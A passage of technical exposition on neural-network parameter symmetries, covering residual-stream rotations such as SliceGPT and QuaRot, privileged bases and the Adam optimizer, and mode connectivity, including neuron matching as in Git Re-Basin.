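- **Softmax at the output.** Adding the same vector to the unembedding weights of every token raises all the logits equally, and the softmax removes the difference. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues call this a translation symmetry. It changes the logits but not the predicted probabilities.

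A rotation of an MLP layer's hidden units cannot be fully absorbed into the model's weights. *GaugeQuant* points out that the next matrix can undo the rotation, but no earlier matrix can apply it, because elementwise operations separate the earlier matrices from the hidden vector. The model would have to perform the rotation as an extra step on every input.

### Rotating the whole residual stream

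A change of basis in the residual stream involves the whole network, since every layer reads from the stream and writes to it. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix, meaning that $Q^\top Q = I$. Let the columns of $E$ be the token embeddings and $U$ the unembedding matrix, and let $W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ stand for any matrix that reads from or writes to the stream. The transformation is

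$$E \to QE, \qquad W_{\text{in}} \to W_{\text{in}} Q^\top, \qquad W_{\text{out}} \to Q W_{\text{out}}, \qquad U \to U Q^\top.$$

Output biases and any position vectors are also multiplied by $Q$. The stream now contains $Qx$ wherever it used to contain $x$, and each reading matrix undoes the rotation, because $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top Q x = W_{\text{in}} x$. The activation functions inside the MLP layers therefore receive the same inputs as before.

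Without normalization layers, any invertible matrix would do in place of $Q$. Normalization limits the choice. RMSNorm without learned gains computes $\sqrt{d}\, x / \lVert x \rVert$, and a rotation does not change the length of a vector, so

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{Qx}{\lVert Qx \rVert} = Q\,\sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x \rVert} = Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x).$$

Implementations add a small constant under the square root to avoid division by zero. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves that the identity still holds exactly with this constant and with a single gain shared by all coordinates.

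Real models usually learn a separate gain for each coordinate, and scaling coordinates by different amounts does not commute with rotation. Because the normalized vector goes straight into matrices $W_{\text{in}}$, one can replace each of them by $W_{\text{in}}\,\mathrm{diag}(g)$, where $g$ is the vector of gains, and set the gains to one. The network still computes the same function, and the gains no longer prevent rotation.

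LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which removes the component along $(1, 1, \dots, 1)$. In two dimensions, for example, this sends the vector $(1, 1)$ to zero, but if the vector is first rotated by 45 degrees to $(0, 1.41)$, LayerNorm turns it into $(-1, 1)$. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) therefore converts LayerNorm models to use RMSNorm before rotating them. Subtracting the mean is multiplication by the fixed matrix $M = I - \frac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, so the method multiplies the embeddings and every output matrix by $M$. Everything written to the stream then already has mean zero, and only RMSNorm is needed. The converted model computes the same function, so a general rotation of a LayerNorm model gives an equivalent network with a different architecture. Rotations that keep the all-ones direction fixed can be applied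 without changing the architecture.

### SliceGPT

SliceGPT uses the rotation to make models smaller. Ashkboos and colleagues ran text through a model, collected the normalized vectors $x$ between blocks (a block is an attention or MLP layer), and computed the eigenvectors of $\sum x x^\top$. These are the principal components, ordered by how much of the signal lies along each. After a rotation to these axes, the last coordinates are usually small, and SliceGPT deletes them together with the matching rows and columns of the weight matrices. The rotation changes the model's output only by rounding error, so any larger change comes from the deletion.

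The principal components differed from block to block, so one rotation did not suit the whole network. The method rotates each block differently and inserts a matrix into the residual connection to convert between bases. This goes beyond a parameter symmetry because the original network has no such matrix. The matrix also adds a little computation at run time.

With 25% of the coordinates deleted and no further training, OPT 66B retained 99% of its average accuracy on five standard tasks, LLAMA-2 70B retained 96%, and the much smaller Phi-2 retained 87%. A little fine-tuning raised the figures for LLAMA-2 70B and Phi-2 to 99% and 90%. Prediction of ordinary text worsened more noticeably in some models. Perplexity (the exponential of the cross-entropy loss) rose from 3.32 to 4.60 for LLAMA-2 70B, but only from 9.33 to 9.68 for OPT 66B.

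Ashkboos and colleagues had first planned to compare their method with deleting the rows or columns of smallest norm, but removing just a few columns this way raised perplexity into the thousands. A small norm is therefore not a safe sign that a column is unimportant. The two methods differ both in basis and in how they choose what to delete, and the comparison does not separate these effects.

### Privileged bases

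A privileged basis is a set of coordinate axes that the architecture or training singles out, so that individual coordinates can carry meaning. In *A Mathematical Framework*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues argued that activation functions create one in the MLP layers, because applying a function to each coordinate separately encourages learned features to line up with neurons. The residual stream has no such function acting on its coordinates.

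A hidden layer permits a change of basis $T$ only if $\sigma(Tz) = T'\sigma(z)$ for some matrix $T'$ and all $z$, so that the next weight matrix can undo it. For ReLU, the right-hand side has kinks exactly where some coordinate of $z$ is zero, and the left-hand side has them where some coordinate of $Tz$ is zero. For the two sides to match, each row of $T$ must have a single nonzero entry, which must be positive. $T$ can therefore only reorder the coordinates and rescale them by positive factors, which preserves the axes. Yao and colleagues note that Godfrey and co-workers studied such architecture-induced symmetries in 2022.

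By contrast, a function of the form $\sigma(z) = h(\lVert z \rVert)\,z$, which changes only the length of a vector, commutes with every rotation and privileges no axes. RMSNorm without gains has this form. A privileged basis gives coordinates a chance of being easy to interpret but does not guarantee it, as the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1 show.

### The Adam optimizer

In trained transformers, the coordinates of the residual stream differ statistically from random directions in it, which they should not do if the coordinates are arbitrary. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) confidently ruled out layer normalization and floating-point rounding as causes, and tentatively attributed the difference to the optimizer, Adam.

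Adam is a modification of SGD that gives each weight its own step size:

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i} + \varepsilon}.$$

Here $m_i$ is a running average of the gradient for weight $i$, $v_i$ is a running average of its square, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. On the first step, after a standard correction to the averages, the fraction is almost exactly the sign of the gradient.

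Suppose the gradient for two weights is $(3, 1)$. Adam moves both by the same amount, along $(1, 1)$ up to the step size and an overall minus sign. In an equivalent copy of the network where these two weights are mixed by a 45-degree rotation, the gradient is $(1.41, 2.83)$, and Adam again moves along $(1, 1)$. In the original coordinates, that step is along $(1.41, 0)$, which leaves the second weight unchanged. The two networks computed the same function before the step, but in general they no longer do. SGD keeps them equivalent because its steps along $(3, 1)$ and $(1.41, 2.83)$ are the same step in two coordinate systems.

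*An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) states that if two transformers differ by a rotation of the residual stream and train on the same data in the same order, their outputs stay identical at every step under SGD but not under Adam. So when the random initial weights have no preferred direction and normalization has no separate gains to learn, SGD cannot systematically favour particular coordinates, but Adam can.

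*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) measured the effect in matrix-fitting experiments. After a rotation that mixed all the coordinates, Adam's final matrix differed from the unrotated result by about a third of its size. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs made no difference beyond rounding error, as expected, because Adam respects those symmetries. Gradient descent gave the same matrix in every case. Over twelve problems, the rotated runs were on average no better or worse at recovering the right answer.

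*Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that rotations harm Adam, but it tested a different kind of rotation. A 124-million-parameter transformer trained less well when Adam worked in randomly rotated coordinates, and rotating all the weights together was worse than rotating each layer separately. These rotations mixed weights that play different roles, and the loss is not symmetric under such mixing. The matrix experiments used only rotations that leave the loss unchanged. Adam can therefore benefit from the ordinary weight coordinates in general even if it works equally well in all the equivalent bases of an internal space.

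These results show that Adam can create a privileged basis, but not that it created the ones found in language models. *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a more direct test. A model with 12 million parameters, trained with Adam on simple children's stories, reproduced the outlier channels (coordinates with unusually large values) of larger models. When SGD replaced Adam, the privileged basis did not appear. This supports the provisional conclusion of Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, but the evidence comes from one small model. SGD also tends to train transformers more slowly, so a convincing comparison needs both models to reach a similar loss. Otherwise the SGD model might lack outliers only because it has learned less.

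Outlier coordinates make it hard to run models with 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values. Those values have to cover a range wide enough for a few very large coordinates, which leaves little precision for the rest. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the residual stream to spread the large values over many coordinates. Before rounding, the rotated model computes exactly what the original did. The direction in which the stream was unusually large still exists, but it no longer lies along a coordinate axis, so "coordinate 138" would now refer to something else.

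## Curved low-loss paths between trained networks

Parameter symmetries connect networks that compute exactly the same function. Two training runs with different seeds usually end at different functions, so no symmetry relates them, but a path of low loss may still run from one to the other. A mode is a trained solution with low loss, and mode connectivity is the existence of a continuous path of low loss between two modes. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, define it with a tolerance $\epsilon$. Two weight vectors $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are $\epsilon$-connected if some continuous path $\gamma$ from $\gamma(0) = \theta_A$ to $\gamma(1) = \theta_B$ satisfies

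$$L(\gamma(t)) \le \max\{L(\theta_A), L(\theta_B)\} + \epsilon \quad \text{for all } t \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } 1.$$

With $\epsilon = 0$, the loss on the path never exceeds the loss at the worse of its two ends.

The loss is usually high on the straight line between two trained networks, but in 2018 two groups independently found low-loss paths off this line between large image classifiers. Even simple networks can have a huge number of local minima, and researchers used to picture modes as the bottoms of separate valleys.

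### Training a path with one bend

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained two networks from different random weights, kept both fixed, and searched for a third weight vector $\theta_C$ to serve as the bend in a path of two straight segments:

$$
\gamma(t) =
\begin{cases}
(1 - 2t)\,\theta_A + 2t\,\theta_C & \text{for } t \le \tfrac12, \\
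(2 - 2t)\,\theta_C + (2t - 1)\,\theta_B & \text{for } t \ge \tfrac12.
\end{cases}
$$

The search works as follows.

1. Start $\theta_C$ at the midpoint between the two networks.
2. Draw $t$ at random between 0 and 1 and compute the weights $\gamma(t)$.
3. Compute the loss of that network on a batch of training data, and its gradient.
4. Move $\theta_C$ a small step downhill. On the first segment, its gradient is $2t$ times the network's own gradient, and on the second, $2 - 2t$ times.
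5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the updates converge.

This minimizes the average loss over $t$. The same procedure works for a smooth curve, $(1-t)^2\theta_A + 2t(1-t)\theta_C + t^2\theta_B$, which bends towards $\theta_C$ without passing through it. The table gives results for this curve. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and Penn Treebank is a text collection for next-word prediction.

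| Network and data | Test measure | Two ends | Worst point on curve | Worst point on straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | error | 6.9%, 7.0% | 7.0% | 90% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | error | 5.6%, 5.7% | 6.2% | 80% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | error | 24.4% | 26.1% | 98.8% |
| Recurrent network, Penn Treebank | perplexity | 78.7, 78.9 | 84.0 | 615.7 |

Random guessing among ten classes would also give 90% error, so the straight line passes through networks that perform no better than chance. The path with one sharp bend was usually about as good as the smooth curve, but minimizing the average loss along a path can still leave a short stretch with high error. Between two Wide ResNets, the bent path's test error reached 10.4%, compared with about 4.5% at the ends and at most 4.8% on the smooth curve.

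The paths are not unique either. Garipov and colleagues used different seeds to train two one-bend paths between the same pair of VGG-16 networks. The bends were 29.6 apart in weight space, while the two networks were 50 apart.

### Relaxing a chain of networks

*Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, 2018) adapted a method used in molecular physics to search for the path with the lowest energy barrier between two stable states.

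1. Place a few intermediate networks, called pivots, at equal distances along the straight line.
2. Move each pivot downhill, but only perpendicular to the path, and then space the pivots evenly again. If pivots could also move along the path, they would slide towards the ends and leave the highest stretch unmeasured.
3. Measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbouring pivots, and insert a new pivot where it rises far above the value interpolated from the two neighbours.
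4. Repeat for 14 cycles, with smaller steps in the later ones.

They trained ten networks for each architecture. When the search found a poor path between two of them, they looked for a detour through the others, since a path from A to B and a path from B to C together form a path from A to C.

For a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, the average training loss was 0.016 at the ends and 0.032 at the highest point of the path, while test error rose from 8.5% to 8.9%. For the deepest network, a 100-layer DenseNet, training loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026 and test error from 4.9% to 5.1%. The DenseNet's loss increased fivefold but stayed far below an untrained network's loss of about 2.3, so whether the path counts as flat depends on the comparison. The weakest result among the deep networks was for a 56-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, whose training loss rose from 0.043 to 0.298 and test error from 30.3%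 to 32.4%.

A path found in this way gives an upper limit on the barrier between two networks, because the search may have missed a path with a lower barrier. Draxler and colleagues conjectured that all the low-loss weights of a network form a single connected set. Paths among ten networks per architecture are consistent with this conjecture but cannot establish it.

### How the networks along a path differ

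Networks with equally low loss can make different predictions. Garipov and colleagues tested this for ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100 by averaging the predictions of the network at one end of a path with those of a network further along it. Averaging can reduce the error only if the two networks compute different functions. The error began to fall when the second network was about a tenth of the way along the path, and from $t = 0.4$ the pair did as well as two independently trained networks.

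They also constructed a trivial path for comparison. In a ReLU network with $n$ layers, multiplying every weight matrix by $t$ and the bias of the $i$-th layer by $t^i$ multiplies the logits by $t^n$, so the top-scoring class stays the same for any $t > 0$. Any two such networks can therefore be joined by a path through the origin of weight space, and every point on it except the origin has the same accuracy as the endpoint on its side. The loss still rises substantially along the path because the predictions become less confident, so a flat accuracy curve alone is weak evidence of connectivity.

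The bend in a trained path has as many adjustable weights as either endpoint and is trained on the same data, so the search in effect trains a third network with the extra requirement that the straight lines from it to the other two have low loss. Its success shows that weight space contains many low-loss solutions, but gives no reason to think that the original two networks use the same internal mechanisms.

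Mode connectivity provides only limited support for the case against weight-level explanations. All networks in a permutation orbit compute the same function, so if an explanation changes across the orbit, the change cannot reflect anything the model does. Along a trained path, the function itself changes, so an explanation that changes with it may be correct at every point.

### A path through a spare neuron

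The $|x|$ network shows how spare capacity can create a low-loss path. With only two neurons, one for positive inputs and one for negative, exchanging their roles requires one neuron's incoming weight to pass through zero. That neuron then outputs $0$, and the other is active on at most one of the inputs $3$ and $-3$. The network therefore outputs $0$ on an input where it should output $3$, so the mean squared error reaches at least $9/2 = 4.5$ on every path between the two orderings, however curved.

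A spare third neuron removes the barrier by standing in for the others, as described earlier. The exchange follows a path of seven straight segments in six-dimensional weight space.

| Segment | Incoming weights at its end | Outgoing weights at its end |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $(1, -1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |
| 1. Copy neuron 1's incoming weight to neuron 3 | $(1, -1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |
| 2. Shift the outgoing weight from 1 to 3 | $(1, -1, 1)$ | $(0, 1, 1)$ |
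| 3. Reset neuron 1 to match neuron 2 | $(-1, -1, 1)$ | $(0, 1, 1)$ |
| 4. Shift the outgoing weight from 2 to 1 | $(-1, -1, 1)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ |
| 5. Reset neuron 2 to match neuron 3 | $(-1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ |
| 6. Shift the outgoing weight from 3 to 2 | $(-1, 1, 1)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |
| 7. Reset neuron 3 to zero | $(-1, 1, 0)$ | $(1, 1, 0)$ |

Segments 1, 3, 5 and 7 change only an idle neuron, and segments 2, 4 and 6 shift outgoing weight between two duplicates. Halfway through segment 2, for example, neurons 1 and 3 each have an outgoing weight of $0.5$, and for $x = 3$ the output is $1.5 + 1.5 = 3$. The network computes $|x|$ at every point on this path, unlike the networks on the trained paths.

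Draxler and colleagues explained why their paths were so flat with the same idea, using the example of a helper neuron in a network that computes exclusive-or. If spare capacity is the reason, larger networks should have lower barriers, and both groups found this. In Draxler and colleagues' networks with a single convolutional layer, increasing the width from 12 to 96 channels reduced the rise in training loss on CIFAR-10 from 0.095 to 0.058. But the loss at the ends of the path also fell, and the rise stayed at about 17% of that loss.

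### Theorems for networks with spare neurons

Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021), in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, proved that adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all reordered copies of a minimal network into one connected set. They assume that the smallest zero-loss network has weights that are unique up to reordering.

The connected set is made of flat pieces. In each piece, some neuron is idle or some neurons are duplicates. With two neurons and one spare, there are twelve pieces, and a route like the one in the table passes through seven of them. The theorem excludes ReLU, whose scaling symmetry enlarges each piece. The same moves still work for ReLU, as the $|x|$ example shows. *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* (2026) calls these moves neuron splitting and merging.

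In one small experiment, training reached this set. Şimşek and colleagues generated data with a network of four hidden neurons and trained 50 networks of ten hidden neurons on it, using an activation function chosen to satisfy their theorem. All 50 reached a loss below $10^{-16}$. Each of their 500 hidden neurons either was a copy of one of the original four or belonged to a group whose outgoing weights cancelled. But real-world data do not come from a small network with unique weights, so the theorem does not by itself explain paths between image classifiers.

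Kuditipudi and colleagues started from dropout stability, a property that one can test in a trained network. A network is $\epsilon$-dropout-stable if one can delete at least half the neurons in each hidden layer, rescale the rest, and raise the loss by no more than $\epsilon$. For deep networks, this must also hold when the deletion starts at any later layer. They proved that any two $\epsilon$-dropout-stable ReLU networks are $\epsilon$-connected. With one hidden layer, the path from network A to network B runs as follows.

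1. Change A's outgoing weights until half its neurons are idle and the rest are rescaled. The loss is a convex function of the last layer's weights, so between two settings it never exceeds the higher of their losses.
2. Copy the incoming weights of the half of B that is worth keeping into A's idle neurons, which has no effect on the output.
3. Change the outgoing weights from those of A's half to those of B's half. The output moves gradually from one network's to the other's, and convexity again limits the loss.
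4. Use the neurons that are now idle to put B's neurons in their proper order, and restore the rest of B.

Halfway through step 3, the network outputs the average of the two halves' separate outputs. Its loss is low, but it may compute a different function from either half.

Kuditipudi and colleagues trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits without dropout (randomly switching off neurons), and the networks were still fairly dropout-stable. They also trained two larger networks with dropout and built a path between them along which the loss stayed fairly low. On the straight line between the same two networks, accuracy dropped as low as 10%. *Landscape Connectivity and Dropout Stability of SGD Solutions for Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (2019) extended the argument to show that wider networks are better connected.

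A network with more neurons than it needs can still have zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. For any width, Kuditipudi and colleagues constructed a dataset that two ReLU neurons can fit exactly but on which a network of that width has such solutions. Connectivity therefore depends on the data and on which solutions training finds, as well as on the number of neurons.

### Counting the pieces of the zero-loss set

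In linear networks, which have no activation functions, one can count the separate pieces of the zero-loss set exactly. For example, a network with two weights in a row reproduces its input when $w_2 w_1 = 1$. The solutions form the two branches of a hyperbola, one with both weights positive and one with both negative, and no zero-loss path connects them.

Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, generalized this to $l$ square weight matrices of any size, with square, invertible matrices of inputs and targets. Zero loss requires the product $W_l \cdots W_1$ to equal a fixed invertible matrix, so the first $l - 1$ matrices can be any invertible matrices, and they determine the last. Invertible matrices whose determinants have the same sign are all connected to each other, but a continuous path between matrices with determinants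 of opposite sign must pass through a matrix with determinant zero, which is not invertible. Each of the first $l - 1$ matrices can have a determinant of either sign, so the zero-loss set has $2^{l-1}$ connected components, whatever the width.

A skip connection, which adds a layer's input to its output, can reduce the number of connected components in the set of minima. For three single weights and a target equal to the input, it changes the condition for a minimum from $w_3 w_2 w_1 = 1$ to $w_3(w_2 w_1 + 1) = 1$. The first condition allows any nonzero $w_1$ and $w_2$, which gives four components, one for each quadrant of the plane. The second allows any $w_1$ and $w_2$ except those on the hyperbola $w_2 w_1 = -1$, which divides the plane into three regions and so gives three components. Zhao and colleagues proved this reduction only for single weights, so it is at most a hint about why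 networks with skip connections train well.

Swapping two neurons in a linear network multiplies a weight matrix by a permutation matrix with determinant $-1$, which moves the network to a different component. If every layer has at least two neurons, any two zero-loss solutions are therefore connected after swapping at most one pair of neurons in each hidden layer of one of them. Cyclically permuting three neurons corresponds to a matrix with determinant $+1$, so the original network and the reordered copy are already connected. This argument relies on being able to apply any invertible matrix between layers, which is not possible with ReLU.

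Two networks on the same component may still have an enormous barrier on the straight line between them. If we multiply both incoming weights of the $|x|$ network by $c$ and divide both outgoing weights by $c$, the weights follow a zero-loss curve as $c$ grows from $1$ to $10$. At the midpoint of the straight line between the ends of this curve, the incoming weights are $\pm 5.5$ and the outgoing weights are $0.55$, so the network computes $3.025\,|x|$. If $c$ grows to $1000$ instead, the midpoint network computes about $250\,|x|$. Zhao and colleagues proved that such barriers can occur in any network with a scaling symmetry between its last two layers, provided that the targets are not all zero and a zero-loss solution exists. Under a mild extra condition, reordering the last hidden layer's neurons does not remove them.

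The barrier is bounded if the weights along the scaling orbit are bounded. Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD reaches only a small part of the zero-loss set, which would explain why the loss sometimes stays low along straight paths in practice. They do not give a general theory for nonlinear networks.

### Networks trained with AdamW and Muon

The optimizer also affects which solutions training finds. AdamW is a version of Adam that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, a practice called weight decay. Muon, a newer optimizer, adjusts each matrix of updates so that its singular values (the factors by which it stretches vectors along its principal directions) are roughly equal. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier results showing that AdamW with weight decay of strength $\lambda$ can converge only to solutions in which no weight is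 larger than $1/\lambda$ in absolute value. For Muon, the limit applies to the largest singular value of each weight matrix.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks with one sufficiently wide hidden layer, the zero-loss solutions within each limit are connected by paths that also stay within it. The proof merges neurons that are active on the same training inputs and have outgoing weights of the same sign, or, for AdamW, makes such neurons equal. This eventually leaves half the layer idle, and the path is built using that half. Whether the AdamW and Muon solutions overlap depends on the data and the strength of weight decay.

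In narrow networks the two sets can be separate. Zhang and colleagues constructed a dataset whose inputs come in pairs $x$ and $-x$, and fitted it with two neurons. As in the $|x|$ network, a neuron that switches from one member of a pair to the other must pass through a point where the network outputs zero on one of the two inputs. For suitable data and weight decay, the AdamW and Muon solutions lie on opposite sides of such a switch, and any path between them reaches a loss of at least $\tfrac12$. The choice of optimizer can therefore determine which component a solution lies in, though this example does not show that it does so in large models.

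They found no such separation in experiments with small GPT-2 language models. They trained models of about 30 million parameters on five text datasets, matched the internal coordinates of each pair of models, and then trained a path with one bend, as Garipov and colleagues had done. Along this path, validation loss rose above the level set by the endpoints by 0.04 to 0.06 between two AdamW models and by 0.01 to 0.06 between two Muon models. With matching and a straight path, the rises were 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon.

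A path from an AdamW model to a Muon model, both with about 50 million parameters, also had low loss. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end, 3.48 at the Muon end, and no higher than 3.55 at the five reported points in between. Along the path, the stable rank of the first layer's MLP weights rose steadily from 61 to 140. Stable rank is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared value, and it is high when the matrix stretches many directions about equally. Reordering neurons or rotating the residual stream does not change singular values, so the two models are not just reordered or rotated copies of each other.

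The intermediate models had spectra that neither optimizer typically produces, which suggests that a low-loss path can pass through regions where ordinary training would not end up. On text from a different source than the training data, networks on AdamW–Muon paths between the smaller models also had lower loss than expected from interpolating between the losses at the two ends.

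## Straight paths and matching the neurons of two networks

Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low along the whole straight line between their weight vectors. Every point on that line is a weighted average of the two networks, so low loss there is much more informative about how their weights correspond than low loss along a curved path, which passes through other weights that a search has to find. Linear mode connectivity usually fails for networks trained from different random weights. Reordering the neurons of one network to match those of the other often greatly lowers the loss on the line, sometimes to the level at its ends.

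### The loss barrier

The loss barrier is the largest rise in loss along the path above the level set by its two ends. For a straight line from $\theta_A$ to $\theta_B$ it is

$$B(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{0 \le t \le 1} \Big[ L\big((1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\big) - \big((1-t)\,L(\theta_A) + t\,L(\theta_B)\big) \Big].$$

Two networks with similar loss are linearly mode connected if $B$ is close to zero. They still count as connected if the loss dips between them.

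Papers differ on what to subtract. Ainsworth and colleagues use the plain average of the two end losses, while the definition of $\epsilon$-connected networks in the previous section uses the higher of the two. Both agree with the formula above when the ends have equal loss. If the loss instead climbs linearly from $0.1$ at one end to $0.3$ at the other, the plain average gives a barrier of $0.1$, while the other two versions give $0$. Some papers also measure classification error instead of loss, so barriers from different papers aren't always directly comparable.

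The $|x|$ network and its swapped copy have a barrier that one can compute by hand. The original has incoming weights $(1, -1)$, the copy has $(-1, 1)$, and both have outgoing weights $(1, 1)$. At mixing weight $t$ the incoming weights are $(1 - 2t,\, -(1 - 2t))$, so the mixed network computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big((1-2t)x\big) + \mathrm{ReLU}\big(-(1-2t)x\big) = |1 - 2t|\,|x|.$$

On the inputs $1$ and $-1$ the correct output is $1$, and the squared error is $(1 - |1 - 2t|)^2$. It is $0$ at both ends of the path and $\tfrac14$ a quarter of the way along. At the midpoint all the incoming weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input and the error is $1$. The barrier is therefore $1$. By the argument in the previous section, every path between these two orderings, even a curved one, reaches an error of at least $\tfrac12$.

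If we undo the swap, the two weight vectors coincide and the barrier vanishes. The networks already computed the same function, and the barrier came entirely from the order of their neurons.

### Runs that share an early stretch of training

The term "linear mode connectivity" comes from *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019), a study of how much the randomness of training affects where training ends. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a network for $k$ steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different data orders and different random alterations of the images. They then measured the error at 30 evenly spaced points on the line between the two trained networks. They defined the barrier as the highest error on the line minus the average error of the two ends, and treated barriers under 2 percentage points as zero. Each figure averages nine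 combinations of starting weights and data orders.

With $k = 0$ the copies share their random initial weights but no training. Even so, in every network except the smallest, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. Sharing some training removed the barrier:

| Network | Data | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | none | 0% |
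| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and an epoch is one pass through the training data. The table uses test error. When stability was measured by training error instead, ResNet-50 needed a longer stretch of shared training, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point the researchers tried.

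Copies made later also have less time left to drift apart, which could have produced the same trend. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained the copies of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 for a full-length run from whichever step they started at, and the barriers were the same.

The experiments that split one network into two copies at step $k$ did not include networks trained from separate random weights. For that case, the paper relied on the 2018 studies of curved paths, which found very high error along the straight line between independently trained networks. When the two copies separate, they have the same partly trained neurons in the same positions. Networks with different initial weights have no such shared ordering, so a straight line between them mostly averages unrelated neurons.

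The same test helped explain when a network can be trained after most of its weights have been removed. The procedure is to train a network, delete the weights of smallest magnitude, reset the rest to their values at step $k$ of the first training, and train again. At high levels of deletion, the reduced network matched the full network's accuracy only if two retraining runs with different data orders ended up linearly connected. For the standard ResNet-20, resetting to the initial weights gave a reduced network no better than one chosen at random, but resetting to about step 500 worked. Whether a list of weights to keep was useful thus depended on a particular stretch of early training.

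### The conjecture of Entezari and co-workers

If the barrier between independently trained networks comes only from mismatched neuron order, then reordering should remove it. Entezari and co-workers proposed in 2021 that this is so. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, restate their conjecture formally. For sufficiently wide networks of a given architecture, there is a set $\mathcal{S}$ of weight vectors and a rule $Q$ that assigns a permutation to each member of $\mathcal{S}$, such that

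- a solution found by SGD belongs to $\mathcal{S}$ with high probability, and
- $B\big(Q(\theta_1) \cdot \theta_1,\; \theta_2\big) \approx 0$ for any $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ in $\mathcal{S}$.

The conjecture concerns solutions found by SGD, not all low-loss weights. This restriction is necessary because Ainsworth and colleagues constructed by hand two small networks that both classify perfectly but that no reordering of neurons can connect with a straight low-loss path. The conjecture also applies only to "sufficiently wide" networks, without specifying how wide.

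In the formal version, the permutation depends on $\theta_1$ alone, so a single reordered copy of $\theta_1$ must have a low-loss straight line to every other network in $\mathcal{S}$. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the networks are therefore connected by piecewise straight paths even without being reordered. For example, a path from $\theta_2$ to $\theta_3$ can go straight to the reordered copy of $\theta_1$ and then straight to $\theta_3$. Most experiments test the weaker claim that, for a pair A and B, some reordering of B has a low-loss straight line to A. In this version, the permutation may depend on both networks.

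Experiments can support the weaker claim but can almost never refute it. Even a small network has far too many orderings of its neurons to try them all, so a failed search may have missed an ordering that works.

The original evidence was modest. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Entezari and co-workers searched for permutations by simulated annealing, which tries random changes and accepts fewer harmful ones as it proceeds. The search took days and came close to removing the barrier only for shallow networks trained on handwritten digits. Entezari and co-workers also compared the barriers between independently trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of one network, and could not distinguish them statistically. Ainsworth and colleagues object that this result would also occur if independent networks had real barriers that no reordering could remove, so a convincing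 test has to find a permutation that removes the barrier.

### Three ways to match neurons

In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth and colleagues developed three methods for matching the neurons of two networks. All three leave network A alone and reorder the neurons of network B, which does not change B's function.

**Matching activations.** Run the same $n$ inputs through both networks and record the output of every neuron in one layer. Let $z_k^A$ and $z_k^B$ be the vectors of outputs for input $k$. The method looks for the permutation matrix $P$ that minimizes

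$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big\lVert z_k^A - P z_k^B \big\rVert^2.$$

Reordering a vector does not change its length, so this is the same as maximizing $\sum_k z_k^A \cdot P z_k^B$. Consider a table whose entry $(i, j)$ is the product of the outputs of A's neuron $i$ and B's neuron $j$, summed over the inputs. Each ordering $P$ selects one entry from each row and column, and the sum is the total of those entries. Finding the selection with the largest total is the linear assignment problem. Standard algorithms solve it exactly without trying all the orderings, in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons.

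For the $|x|$ network and its swapped copy on the inputs $1$ and $-1$, the neurons of A have outputs $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and those of B have $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$. The table is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Keeping the order gives a total of $0$ and swapping gives $2$, so the method swaps the neurons back. In a deeper network, the layers are independent, so one can solve them in any order.

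**Matching weights.** The second method needs no data. It searches for the reordering $\pi$ of B that brings its weight vector closest to A's. This means minimizing $\lVert \theta_A - \pi(\theta_B) \rVert^2$ or, equivalently, maximizing the dot product $\theta_A \cdot \pi(\theta_B)$. For the two $|x|$ networks, the dot product is $-1 - 1 + 1 + 1 = 0$ before the swap and $4$ after it.

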